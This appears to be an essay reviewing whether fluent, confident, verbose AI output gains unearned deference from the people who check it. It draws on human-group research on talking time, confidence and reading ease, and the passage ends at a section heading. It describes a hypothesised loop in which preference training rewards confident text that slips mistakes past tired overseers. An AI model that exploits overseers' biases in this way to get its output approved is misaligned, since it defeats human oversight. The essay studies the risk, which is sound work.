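# Do fluent, verbose AI systems gain unearned authority over their human overseers?

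## What overseers do, and what would make an AI system's authority unearned

Human overseers check what an AI system produces and accept, correct or reject it. Much of what they check is text. Large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent, confident prose on almost any subject, and their mistaken answers often read as well as their correct ones.

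Psychologists who study small groups have found that people who talk more and sound more confident tend to become leaders, partly regardless of what they say. An AI system can produce more words than any committee member, so its text may gain influence over overseers in the same way. Unearned authority is the extra deference that comes from how an output reads, beyond what its accuracy justifies. If the effect is real and large, overseers let through mistakes that they would have caught in plainer wording, and many companies and lawmakers are relying on overseers to catch those mistakes.

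### Who checks AI output

Most overseers are ordinary users. Companies that run chatbots tell people that the system can make mistakes and that they should check important information, which blurs the line between user and overseer, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands, blur it further because many stop to ask the user's permission along the way. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since moved much of the step-by-step approval to an automated check, so users probably now spend more of their oversight reading plans and finished work, and less of it approving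 single commands.

Software teams had a formal version of this job long before AI. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a proposed change with a description, and a colleague reviews it before it goes in. AI agents now open pull requests too. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites repository research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and other automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place. But when people did review AI-generated code, they went through 11.8% more rounds than they did on code written by people, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that the paper also cites.

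Professionals who sign off on AI-written drafts are overseers too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. A language model had made them up and formatted them like real citations.

Raters are overseers who compare answers so that developers can train a model on their choices. To build a chat model, the developer first trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. This alone produces fluency, since grammatical text is a good prediction whether or not its content is true. The developer then turns the network into an assistant, usually by training it on example conversations and then by preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that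 human or machine raters prefer (often through a reward model, a second network that predicts the raters' choices). Developers also train on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code that must pass tests. Where no automatic check is possible, training relies on the rater's impression, so a rater who prefers a confident answer and misses its mistake can reinforce both the confidence and the mistake.

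Mitchell and colleagues think something similar could happen after release. Tired overseers would approve a plan quickly because its rationale is fluent, the developer would treat the approval as a sign of success, and later versions would produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and do not measure it.

### Five things that "trust in AI" can mean

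A lawyer reading an AI-drafted memo on whether a contract clause is enforceable may find it believable, which is a judgement about its credibility. She may say in a survey that she trusts the system, which is stated trust. She may adopt the memo's conclusion instead of working the question out or looking up the cases, which is deference. Deference to a wrong conclusion is overreliance. If the memo circulates in her firm and the partners start to organise their discussion around it, as they would around a senior colleague's view, it has gained authority over a group.

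These do not always match in practice, and stated trust is an especially poor guide to the rest. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers in 2026 and found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verify it before committing it. So at least 48% of the developers both lack full trust in the code and sometimes commit it unchecked. A possible explanation, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is that trust shapes the intention to rely on a system, while time pressure and workload also affect what people do. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, measured how often participants used the system's predictions separately from how much they said they trusted it.

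Deference can be reasonable, as when people defer to doctors and accountants. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an argument by Hauswald that AI can count as an authority in a functional sense, because the gap in knowledge, the opacity and the deference resemble those found with human experts. Philosophers disagree over how a sensible person should treat such an authority, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out two positions. On the preemptive view, the authority's output replaces one's own reasons for and against a claim. On the total evidence view, which the paper finds more promising, the output is one more reason to weigh alongside the others. The total evidence view is fairly clearly the better one for an overseer, whose job is to supply a judgement that does not simply copy the system's. If she lets the output replace her own reasons, she has stopped overseeing,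 even if the system is usually right.

Overreliance is the easiest of the five to measure, because researchers can give people wrong answers and count how many accept them. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but almost nobody did when AI was available. Participants with AI answered correctly about a third as often as those without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors helped, but people still declined to answer far less often than they did without AI.

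*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that the final result looks the same whether a person weighed the advice and reasonably went along with it or accepted it blindly. A high count of accepted errors therefore shows that errors are getting through, but not why. Some overreliance is unavoidable when using any adviser who is sometimes wrong.

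### Four features of a text, apart from its content

One possible reason is the writing, which can vary in length, verbosity and fluency. Length is the number of words, and verbosity is length beyond what the content needs, so a ten-page answer to a question that needs ten pages isn't verbose. Fluency is how smooth and well formed the text is. Psychologists also speak of processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to take in. A long answer can be fluent in every sentence and still be hard to take in as a whole.

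Expressed confidence is how sure the text sounds. "The clause is void" expresses more confidence than "the clause is probably void", though both may rest on the same evidence. Readers would like confidence to be calibrated, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. In ordinary conversation, people are expected not to assert things they have no evidence for. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that readers may extend this expectation to AI output, although a model produces its wording by a quite different process from a person who means to inform.

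The remaining feature is conversational tone, which covers addressing the reader, showing sympathy and asking follow-up questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) tested one example, clarifying questions that a chatbot asks before it answers. People who received them were more confident in using the response unchanged than those who did not (a mean of 68.1 against 61.1). Their confidence was higher for both correct responses (78.1 against 69.8) and flawed ones (63.1 against 56.8).

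Chatbots tend to combine all of this with what Ibrahim and colleagues call expert mimicry (citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing), so it is hard to tell which feature is responsible for any effect on overseers. The features can also conflict. Adding "probably" and "in most jurisdictions" makes an answer longer and less confident. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear would favour text that is easy to skim, which may well be shorter.

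### Measuring unearned authority

The definition of unearned authority becomes testable as an experimental contrast. Take a set of answers, some right and some wrong. Write each answer twice, once tersely and once at length in fluent prose, with the same claims and the same mistakes in both versions. Give each reviewer one version at random and record how often reviewers accept. Correctness is the same on both sides, so any difference in acceptance comes from the style. For wrong answers the effect is

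$$E_{\text{wrong}} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong, fluent}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong, terse})$$

and $E_{\text{right}}$ is the same difference for right answers.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers are right. A reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones when the text is terse, and 97% and 60% when it is long and fluent.

| | Terse | Long and fluent |
|---|---|---|
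| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 77.6 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 88 | 85.6 |

So $E_{\text{wrong}}$ is 20 percentage points, $E_{\text{right}}$ is 2, and accepted errors rise from 8 to 12. The longer text does have a benefit, since the reviewer now rejects fewer good answers. But of the 5.6 extra acceptances, 4 are mistakes. Whether this is a bad trade depends on the costs. If wrongly rejecting a good answer costs more than 2.5 times as much as accepting a bad one, the long text comes out ahead. In most review jobs the costs presumably run the other way. (Accepted errors can rise because the reviewer tells right from wrong less well, or because she now needs more suspicion before she flags anything. Separating the two takes a further calculation.)

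The contrast shows that style affects acceptance, but not that the extra acceptance is unearned. Suppose that in everyday use the system's long answers were right 90% of the time and its terse ones 80%. A reviewer who accepted long answers more readily would then be following a useful clue. At the acceptance rates above, she would let through 6 errors per 100 long answers and 8 per 100 terse ones. An experiment that held correctness fixed would remove the link between length and accuracy that made her habit sensible, and it would still find the 20-point gap. To call the extra acceptance unearned, we also need to know how well style tracks accuracy outside the laboratory.

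The effect of style is also hard to measure in practice. No text is free of style, so the size of the effect depends on the baseline. If the baseline is so terse that reviewers reject good answers, fluent prose will look like an improvement. Rewriting an answer at length also tends to add content, such as a reason or an example. A reader who accepts the answer because of an added reason is responding to an argument, which is what overseers should do. Experimenters can avoid this by adding only padding, but then the text looks less like what AI systems produce.

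Few studies meet this standard. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of which contained planted errors. When the answer was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct judgement was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. This suggests that more words don't always mean more deference. But the researchers grouped the answers by word count afterwards, so each group contained different questions and only two or three wrong answers. The errors in the medium group may just have been easier to spot. The longest answer was also only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

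Data from real use raise the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude. In the 1,209 where Claude produced a document, an app or some other finished piece of work, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2). Polished output may have made users less careful, but Anthropic notes that the tasks may have needed less factual precision, or that users may have tested the work outside the chat. In code review, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research that links the descriptions agents write for their changes to whether projects merge those changes. A good description might persuade the reviewer, or it might simply accompany good code. Claude Code's approval figures show that users reject plans, which are usually wordier, far more often than single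 commands, but plans and commands differ in much besides length, so this isn't evidence against an effect of verbosity.

### Automation bias and the EU's rule about it

Researchers worried about people accepting machine output long before machines wrote fluent prose. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Much of the early work on it concerned aviation, where the output was an alarm or a reading on a display. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the opposite error, ignoring a system that is right, "disuse". Mitchell and colleagues list related problems, including anchoring, where people agree more with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and approval fatigue, where people who face repeated prompts stop paying attention to them.

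Unearned authority is narrower than automation bias. A reviewer who approves everything because she is exhausted shows severe automation bias but no style effect, since she accepts terse and fluent errors alike. Marcoccia and colleagues compared having AI advice with having none, so their results show strong overreliance but not how much of it, if any, came from the wording. The distinction matters for remedies because changing how a system writes will do little for an overseer who isn't reading.

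Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. It also covers the broader concept of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. The Article sets no standard for how many errors they should catch, and overseers can be aware of a bias without being able to resist it.

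The duty does not apply yet, either. After amendments in 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Even after those dates, Article 14 generally won't cover someone who uses a chatbot to draft an email or reviews an agent's code for an ordinary website.

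### The argument, premise by premise

The case that fluent, verbose AI systems gain unearned authority over their overseers rests on four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. **Among people, talk and confidence win influence regardless of quality.** The strong form of this is the babble hypothesis, on which the quantity of a person's talk, and not its quality, determines who is seen as leader. The argument needs only a weaker form, in which talk and confidence add something beyond quality. Studies that measured the quality of contributions well, and found that talking time and confidence then made no difference to influence, would refute it.

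2. **People respond to AI text in the same way.** This could fail even if the claim about human groups holds. A person who talks at length spends effort and takes up other people's time, so listeners may read the talk as a sign of commitment or knowledge. Words cost a language model almost nothing, and readers who know this may discount them. Well-run style contrasts in which acceptance of wrong answers stayed flat, or fell, as the text became longer and more confident would count heavily against the claim.

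3. **The cues do not track accuracy well enough to justify the response.** The refutation would be a finding that long or confident answers are more often right in real use, by a margin that matches the extra acceptance they receive. A weak correlation would not be enough. A correlation that held for one model or one kind of question would rescue deference only there.

4. **The result is worse review.** Reviewers might accept more fluent errors and still do better overall, if they also stopped rejecting enough good answers. Or another safeguard might catch what they miss, as automated tests do for some faulty code. Evidence that harmful errors do not become more common in the work that overseers finally approve, under realistic conditions, would refute this claim.

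The argument could most easily do without the claim about human groups. That claim gives a reason to expect the effect and some idea of the mechanism, but experiments on AI text could show that style sways overseers even if talkative people had no advantage over quiet ones. The argument does need the claim about accuracy, because if the extra trust people place in long, confident answers matched how much more reliable those answers were, overseers would be right to defer to style.

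## Talking time and leadership in human groups

Around 1950, the Harvard researcher Robert Bales began giving small groups a problem to discuss without appointing a leader. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded who made each remark. One or two members usually did much of the talking, and the others tended to credit them with leading the discussion. Psychologists call it leader emergence when people in a group without an appointed leader come to see someone as leading it.

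*Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren et al., 2020) describes the correlation between speaking time and leader emergence as large and well established. Some psychologists went further and proposed the babble hypothesis, in which the quality of what people say plays no role. But the correlation alone can't even show that talking helps people become leaders. Groups may give more speaking time to people who already have status, and someone who knows a lot about the problem may both talk more and deserve to lead.

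### Experiments on quantity and quality

Riecken (1958) tested whether talkative people get their way because they have better ideas. He had small groups of students discuss several problems, noted who talked most and least, and then secretly gave one of those two a hint to a good solution for the next problem. Groups were more likely to adopt the same solution when the talkative member had the hint. However, Riecken did not control who was talkative, so the talkative members may have been better at arguing, or may already have won the others' respect in the earlier discussions.

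Bavelas, Hastorf and colleagues (1965) experimentally changed how much people talked. Each student in a discussion group had a box with a red and a green light that the other students couldn't see. The experimenters said green meant the student was helping the discussion and red meant he was holding it back. In fact, they picked a student who had said little in the first discussion, gave him green lights for speaking in the second, and gave the others red lights when they spoke. He talked more, and the others ranked him higher for leadership than they had before. Part of the change lasted into a third discussion without the lights.

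This is fairly good evidence that talking more raises a person's standing, since the experimenters chose who would talk more. But the lights also misled students about the quality of their contributions. Students who kept seeing red had reason to think their ideas were poor and somebody else should take over. The favoured student had reason to feel confident, and the others may have responded to his confidence.

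Stang (1973) replaced the live group with a recorded discussion in which the speakers talked different amounts. Listeners gave higher leadership ratings to speakers who talked more, but they liked the moderate talker best, so talking the most did not improve their impression of a speaker in every respect.

To show whether quality matters too, an experiment has to vary both how much someone says and how good it is. Sorrentino and Boutillier (1975) did this by placing a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenters, in each group. The confederate spoke a lot or a little, and made good contributions or poor ones. Group members gave the talkative confederate higher leadership ratings whether or not the contributions were good. But quality did affect how competent and influential they thought the confederate was, and how much they thought the confederate had contributed to the task.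 Sorrentino and Boutillier suggested that people read quantity as a sign of motivation and quality as a sign of ability.

If that is right, the group members thought that the person who cared most about the task should lead it, and they took talk as evidence of caring, so they weren't misjudging competence. Regula and Julian (1973) had also varied both quantity and quality, but their result was less reassuring. The quantity of a member's contributions affected how much power people thought that member had to influence others, and the quality did not.

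MacLaren and colleagues criticize many of the earlier experiments for restricting how participants could communicate, what reliable information they had, or both. When one member of the group is a scripted confederate and the laboratory session is short, the others have little chance to find out that the talk is empty, whereas in a longer task they can see the consequences of bad advice.

### Thirty-three groups and two computer games

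MacLaren and colleagues therefore gave their participants a longer task and let them talk freely. They recorded 256 college students in 33 groups of four to ten, according to *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be...* (Dolan, 2021). Each group had 10 minutes to plan and 60 minutes to play a computer simulation, either the military-themed BCT Commander or the business-themed CleanStart. The researchers picked one member of each group at random as the "operator", who worked the game's controls for everybody.

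The researchers measured each student's speaking time from the recordings and leadership by votes. After the planning and again after the game, each student named one to five people who had emerged as leaders.

Students who spoke for longer received more votes, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality, gender, earlier knowledge of the game and who was the operator. *Speaking Time and Leadership* (MacLaren, 2021) describes the link with speaking time as far stronger than the links with cognitive ability and personality. Gender had the next strongest link, though a much weaker one. Men tended to speak more than women, but even after adjusting for this, the researchers found that men received about one extra vote on average, which is a lot in groups that averaged about eight people. The gap was larger among the students with the most votes. The researchers could not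 link the extra vote to any observable sign that men participated better.

The controls make it much less likely that talking time predicts votes simply because bright or outgoing students talk more and also win votes for those traits. They do less to show that the quality of what students say is irrelevant, because an intelligence score doesn't measure the quality of each contribution. A clever student may have nothing useful to say about where to send a tank company. To test the strong babble hypothesis properly, researchers would need a good measure of how useful each contribution was. MacLaren told Dolan that they may not yet have found the best way to quantify the content of speech without introducing the observer's own bias.

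### How the two-stage method separates talk from its causes

Researchers can control only for traits they have measured. An ambitious student, for example, might talk more and also seek leadership in other ways. The group might also decide early on that a student is in charge and then let him talk more. Statisticians call both problems endogeneity.

Suppose student $i$ speaks for $T_i$ minutes and receives $V_i$ votes, and let $X_i$ stand for the measured traits. Then

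$$V_i = a + bT_i + cX_i + e_i$$

where $b$ is the number of votes that an extra minute of talk brings and $e_i$ contains everything unmeasured, including ambition. An ordinary regression finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that best fit the data. If ambitious students talk more, it gives talk some of the credit that belongs to ambition, and $b$ comes out too high.

MacLaren and colleagues used two-stage least squares, a standard way round this. The method needs an instrument, which is a variable $Z_i$ that changes how much people talk but has no other connection with their votes. The first stage predicts each student's speaking time from the instrument and the measured traits:

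$$\hat{T}_i = p + qZ_i + rX_i$$

The second stage puts this predicted time in place of the real one:

$$V_i = a + b\hat{T}_i + cX_i + e_i$$

Because ambition doesn't affect the instrument, it can no longer inflate $b$ through the differences in talk that the instrument produces.

In an invented example, a coin toss decides which students must read incoming messages aloud to their group. On average, these students speak for 6 minutes more than the others and receive 0.9 more votes, so the estimated effect of speaking is $0.9 / 6 = 0.15$ votes per minute. An ordinary regression on the same students might have given 0.25, with the difference due to ambitious students both talking more and winning more votes.

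The method depends heavily on the instrument affecting votes only through talking. If groups gave the readers 0.3 votes because the job looked important, only 0.6 votes would come from talking, and the correct answer would be 0.10. With a single instrument, the data would not reveal this error. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because a randomly assigned role can still make its holder look like a leader.

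MacLaren and colleagues found that speaking time kept its direct effect when they accounted for endogeneity in this way. This is useful evidence against the idea that talk only reflects status or ambition, but much weaker evidence that content doesn't matter, because the method estimates the combined effect of talking and whatever usually comes with it. In the invented example, the students who read messages aloud also gave their groups information, and their groups may have voted for them in thanks.

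MacLaren raised the same doubt with Dolan. Speaking time could matter in itself, or it could stand in for other things talkative people do, such as interrupting, adopting a certain posture or changing the pitch of their voice. It could also stand in for sounding confident, which people often take as a sign of competence (the confidence heuristic).

### A simulated climb of Everest

In *Signaling with babble?* (2025), Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues repeated the test with a different task. They also asked whether people notice how much their teammates talk, because talk can work as a signal only if they do.

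*Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), an article from Louisiana State University, describes a study in which researchers organised 198 students into 38 teams. The teams met over Zoom and tried to get a party of climbers up a simulated Mount Everest. Members had different pieces of information, such as the weather forecast or the climbers' health, and teams that failed to share them did worse. The researchers assigned the roles at random. They calculated each person's share of the talking from the recordings, and in a survey afterwards the students ranked who had led the most and rated how much each teammate had spoken.

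On average, students who spoke more ranked higher as leaders. Their teammates could tell fairly well who had spoken more, and students whom teammates saw as speaking more were also more likely to emerge as leaders. The perceptions are weaker evidence than the recordings, because perceived speaking time and leadership rankings came from the same people in the same survey. A student who already saw a teammate as the leader might well remember that teammate as talking a lot. This bias can't explain the link between recorded speaking time and leadership.

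Loignon and colleagues also looked at whether people spoke steadily or in bursts. This pattern was not related to the rankings in the same way as the amount of talk, and the study's design couldn't show whether speech patterns affected the rankings.

Unlike MacLaren and colleagues, they found no significant gender differences in leader emergence once they took speaking time into account. This may be because the task, the online setting and the way of measuring leadership were different. A non-significant result in 38 teams also doesn't show that the gap was zero. It's still unclear how much of an advantage men have when they talk as much as women do, though both teams of researchers found that speaking time mattered more than gender.

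The study is good evidence that talking more raises a person's standing. LSU presents it as confirmation of the babble hypothesis, which makes the stronger claim that the quality of the talk doesn't matter. But the students who spoke more may also have shared more of the information their team needed, so the study can't rule out that quality mattered.

### Does status come before the talk?

The same Everest data contain direct evidence that status makes people talk more. One student in each team was randomly assigned the title of leader. These leaders spoke two and a half times as much as ordinary team members and four times as much as observers, according to the Center for Creative Leadership's *Chatterboxes in Charge* (2025), by two of the researchers. Because the assignment was random, the leaders could have been more extraverted than the others only by chance.

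The Center calls these students leaders in name only, with no rewards to hand out and no special information, but it also says they decided when the team moved on to the next stage. They would have had to ask whether everybody was ready and announce the decision, so part of their extra talk may have come from this duty rather than from the title or other people's deference.

Students asked to rank who led the most may well put the official leader first, whatever that person said. If holding the official leader role also makes people talk more, the plain correlation between speaking time and leadership rankings overstates the effect of speaking time. The role can't serve as an instrument for speaking time either, because it clearly could affect the rankings in other ways.

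*Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* found that the amount a person spoke was the best predictor of how often others chose that person as a leader, but assigned leaders did not speak significantly more than anybody else in any part of the session. Emergent leaders spoke early but did not go on to dominate the discussion. Their leadership scores accounted for about 19% of the variation in how much people spoke in the first fifth of the discussion, but only about 9% in the third and fourth fifths.

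The early talk is consistent with speaking helping to create status, because in the first few minutes the group has had little time to decide who should speak most. But if the team members already knew each other, someone with a good reputation may have felt freer to speak first.

A wish to lead could also make people speak up early. *Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange* examined 176 three-person groups that each elected a leader within a four-minute session. Leaders made more contributions than followers (by about 0.41 standard deviations), and their contributions lasted longer in total (by about 0.63). They started the group's interaction 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They also reported a much stronger wish to be leader than followers did. People who want the job may talk more to get it, and a group with four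 minutes to choose a leader may be glad to pick someone willing.

Causation very probably runs in both directions. The experiments by Bavelas and colleagues and by Sorrentino and Boutillier show that talking can raise a person's leadership ratings, and the Everest roles show that having a leadership role can make a person talk more. The two effects can also reinforce each other within a single meeting. A member who speaks early gains some standing, and the others then leave more room for her, so her total speaking time reflects both effects. The claim that talk wins influence therefore survives the reverse-causation objection, but the raw correlation exaggerates the size of the effect.

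### Does talk carry real contributions?

Talkative people may mostly be doing the work of a leader. MacLaren gives the example of someone who calls a meeting to order, summarises the background, answers questions and sets out the next steps. She will probably speak more than anyone else, and her colleagues will be right to say that she led. He also notes that group discussion exercises have had some success in predicting how well people later perform as leaders. But he cites research in which communicating enough made people look like good leaders even when their communication was ineffective or counterproductive.

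Talking more may also be a sign of ability, even when the talk itself adds little. *Talkativeness and verbal aptitude* compared people's scores on the verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, with how much they talked while getting acquainted or solving a problem together. Verbal aptitude was unrelated to how much people talked overall, but those with higher scores paused longer or more often within their turns, apparently to think. LSU quotes the Everest researchers as saying that speaking time is correlated with measures of intelligence but may be a better sign of dominance. The evidence is mixed, and a weak link between talking time and ability would not justify the very strong link between talking time and leadership votes.

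Content seems to matter more when people have something at stake. *Communication and emergent group leadership* re-analysed discussions that Pavitt and colleagues had collected in the 1990s. Some came from groups of strangers doing an exercise, and others from standing groups whose task had real consequences for their members. In the standing groups, but not among the strangers, what people said appeared to affect perceptions of leadership over and above how much they said.

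This is the most important evidence against the strong babble hypothesis, because nearly all the famous results come from strangers doing exercises. But it is only one re-analysis, and the two kinds of group differed in more than their stakes, since members of standing groups also know from experience whose advice has turned out well. Either explanation would suggest that how much someone talks matters most when people have little else to judge them by. A new user of an AI system may be in that position, but an overseer who has spent months checking its work and finding its errors may not be.

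### Leadership votes and decisions

MacLaren and colleagues counted leadership nominations, and Loignon and colleagues used rankings. Both methods measure who is seen as a leader, which can differ from who influences the group's decisions. A student could receive many votes for organising the discussion while the group followed somebody else's plan.

Riecken's experiment comes closest to measuring influence on a decision, because he recorded whether the group adopted the solution. His result suggests that talkative people have more influence, but he did not manipulate how much they talked. Sorrentino and Boutillier manipulated this, but they measured influence through ratings, which the quality of what people said also affected. So there is strong evidence that talking more makes people look like leaders, but considerably weaker evidence that it gets bad ideas accepted, which matters more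 for overseers.

Most of the research uses groups of peers and relies on their own judgements of who led. MacLaren told Dolan that few studies have looked at groups where status is known in some other way, such as through formal positions, and that their findings are less consistent than those of the laboratory work. An overseer has a formal position. She can reject the AI system's output, and nobody is asking her to choose a leader.

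Finally, the people in these studies had to share a limited amount of time. In a typical five-person team, according to the Center for Creative Leadership, the most talkative member speaks more than three of the others combined. While that person talks, nobody else can, and the others have to sit through it. LSU advises colleagues of a dominant speaker to speak up more, to "dilute" the signal. Speaking time in a group therefore partly measures who got the floor and who gave way. Someone who reads a long AI answer hasn't given up a turn to speak, and can skim it or stop. A live meeting with an AI teammate that talks would be closer to the conditions in which psychologists found the effect.

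## Confidence and ease of reading as signs of competence

A written answer can sound confident, read smoothly and run on for pages. Psychologists have studied how people respond to each of these qualities, mostly using advisers, witnesses and short printed texts. The evidence is strongest for expressed confidence. Ease of reading has also swayed people in some well-known experiments, though attempts to repeat the effect have not always worked. Length seems to matter most to readers who aren't thinking hard about the content.

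### Confident advisers

The confidence heuristic got its name from experiments on financial advice. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. His confidence affected how much they thought he knew and, in the third experiment, how many of his judgments they thought were correct.

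The two advisers in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) always predicted the same direction, and both were right on 18 of 24 trials. The overconfident adviser was 15 percentage points more confident each time, so if the other gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, he gave it 80%.

The students may not have been using confidence as a sign of competence at all, though. Whenever both advisers got the direction right, the overconfident one had come closer to what happened. Suppose that 100 stocks each have a 65% chance of rising. An adviser who says 80% will be closer than one who says 65% on about 65 of them. A fairer test is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the stock rises, 0 if it doesn't) and take the average, so that a lower score is better:

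$$\text{says 65\%:}\quad 0.65 \times 0.35^2 + 0.35 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{says 80\%:}\quad 0.65 \times 0.20^2 + 0.35 \times 0.80^2 = 0.25$$

An adviser who said 50% every time would also score 0.25, so by this measure the overconfidence has removed all the value of the forecasts. But someone who watched the results one at a time would see the overconfident adviser do better about two times out of three. Price and Stone raise a similar possibility, that students liked the extreme adviser because his judgements were easier to tell apart.

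Some people seem to take high confidence as a sign of less expertise. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although this difference disappeared when there were cues that the outcome was fairly certain. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying their confidence, even if this lowered their average confidence. Price and Stone, however, had found that students who enjoy effortful thinking leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. Both results could be right, because enjoying thought and stopping to reflect are different traits, but it would be unwise to assume that thoughtful overseers aren't swayed by confidence.

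Confidence may also help to explain why dominant people gain influence in groups. In the second of two studies by Anderson and Kilduff (2009), which PsyBlog describes, groups competed at maths problems. Members in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63% of the time and those in the bottom quarter 36%, although they were equally competent, as Anderson explains in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*. Their teammates still saw the dominant members as more competent. If dominant and less dominant members were right equally often when they answered, the dominant ones gave 1.75 times as many correct answers and wrong answers alike. A teammate who remembered the correct answers better than the mistakes would overrate the dominant members. But dominant people sounded surer and also spoke up more, so the study can't separate the effect of confidence from that of talking time.

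Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) studied overconfidence more directly and found that highly confident people attained higher status whether or not their ability justified the confidence, according to Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*. Kennedy and colleagues add that the earlier work was limited because other group members were unlikely to discover how able anyone really was.

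### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Besides good prose, the sources of processing fluency include the contrast between print and background, the readability of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, according to *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021). Experimenters can therefore make a statement easier to take in without changing its wording.

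In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in red or blue type, which was easy to see, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which was harder. Participants judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often than that. Half of the statements named obscure cities, so many participants presumably had little other basis for judging them. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make it seem truer. If so, smooth prose should have this effect as well.

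That conclusion now looks too broad. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, varied colour contrast in two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them any truer. The theory predicts a stronger effect when an easy statement comes as a surprise after several hard ones, but the studies found no effect there either. They then combined their results with the published studies and concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

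A language model has more control over its wording than over the colour of its text, but one finding about wording has also held up poorly when retested. Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated an experiment in which concretely worded statements had seemed truer than abstract ones. They found differences of only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations. If the differences between readers follow a bell curve, about 53 or 54 readers in 100 would lean towards the concrete version, compared with 50 if wording had no effect. An effect that small would hardly matter to an overseer.

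Relying on ease of reading can also be reasonable. True statements may on the whole be easier to process than false ones, for example because people have seen them before, and readers may have learned to use this. Experimenters have reversed the effect by first teaching participants that the easy-to-read statements tended to be false. So an overseer who learns that a system's mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers might stop treating smoothness as a sign that an answer is right.

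### Fluent lecturers

Ease can mislead people about their own understanding as well as about a claim. Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues (2013) showed students a short video of an instructor explaining a scientific idea. In one version she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. The students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

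In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues later used a 22-minute lecture, which is closer to real teaching. Students rated the fluent instructor more highly, but their test scores did not consistently differ. In *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues again found that students taught by a fluent instructor were more confident in their learning but did not learn more.

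These findings seem more reliable than the ones about coloured type, and arguably matter more for oversight. A reviewer has to decide when she has understood a change well enough to approve it, and a smooth explanation could make her stop checking too early. But a fluent lecturer also looks confident and engaged, partly through posture and eye contact that printed text lacks, so the experiments don't show that ease of processing alone produced the effect.

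### Needlessly long words

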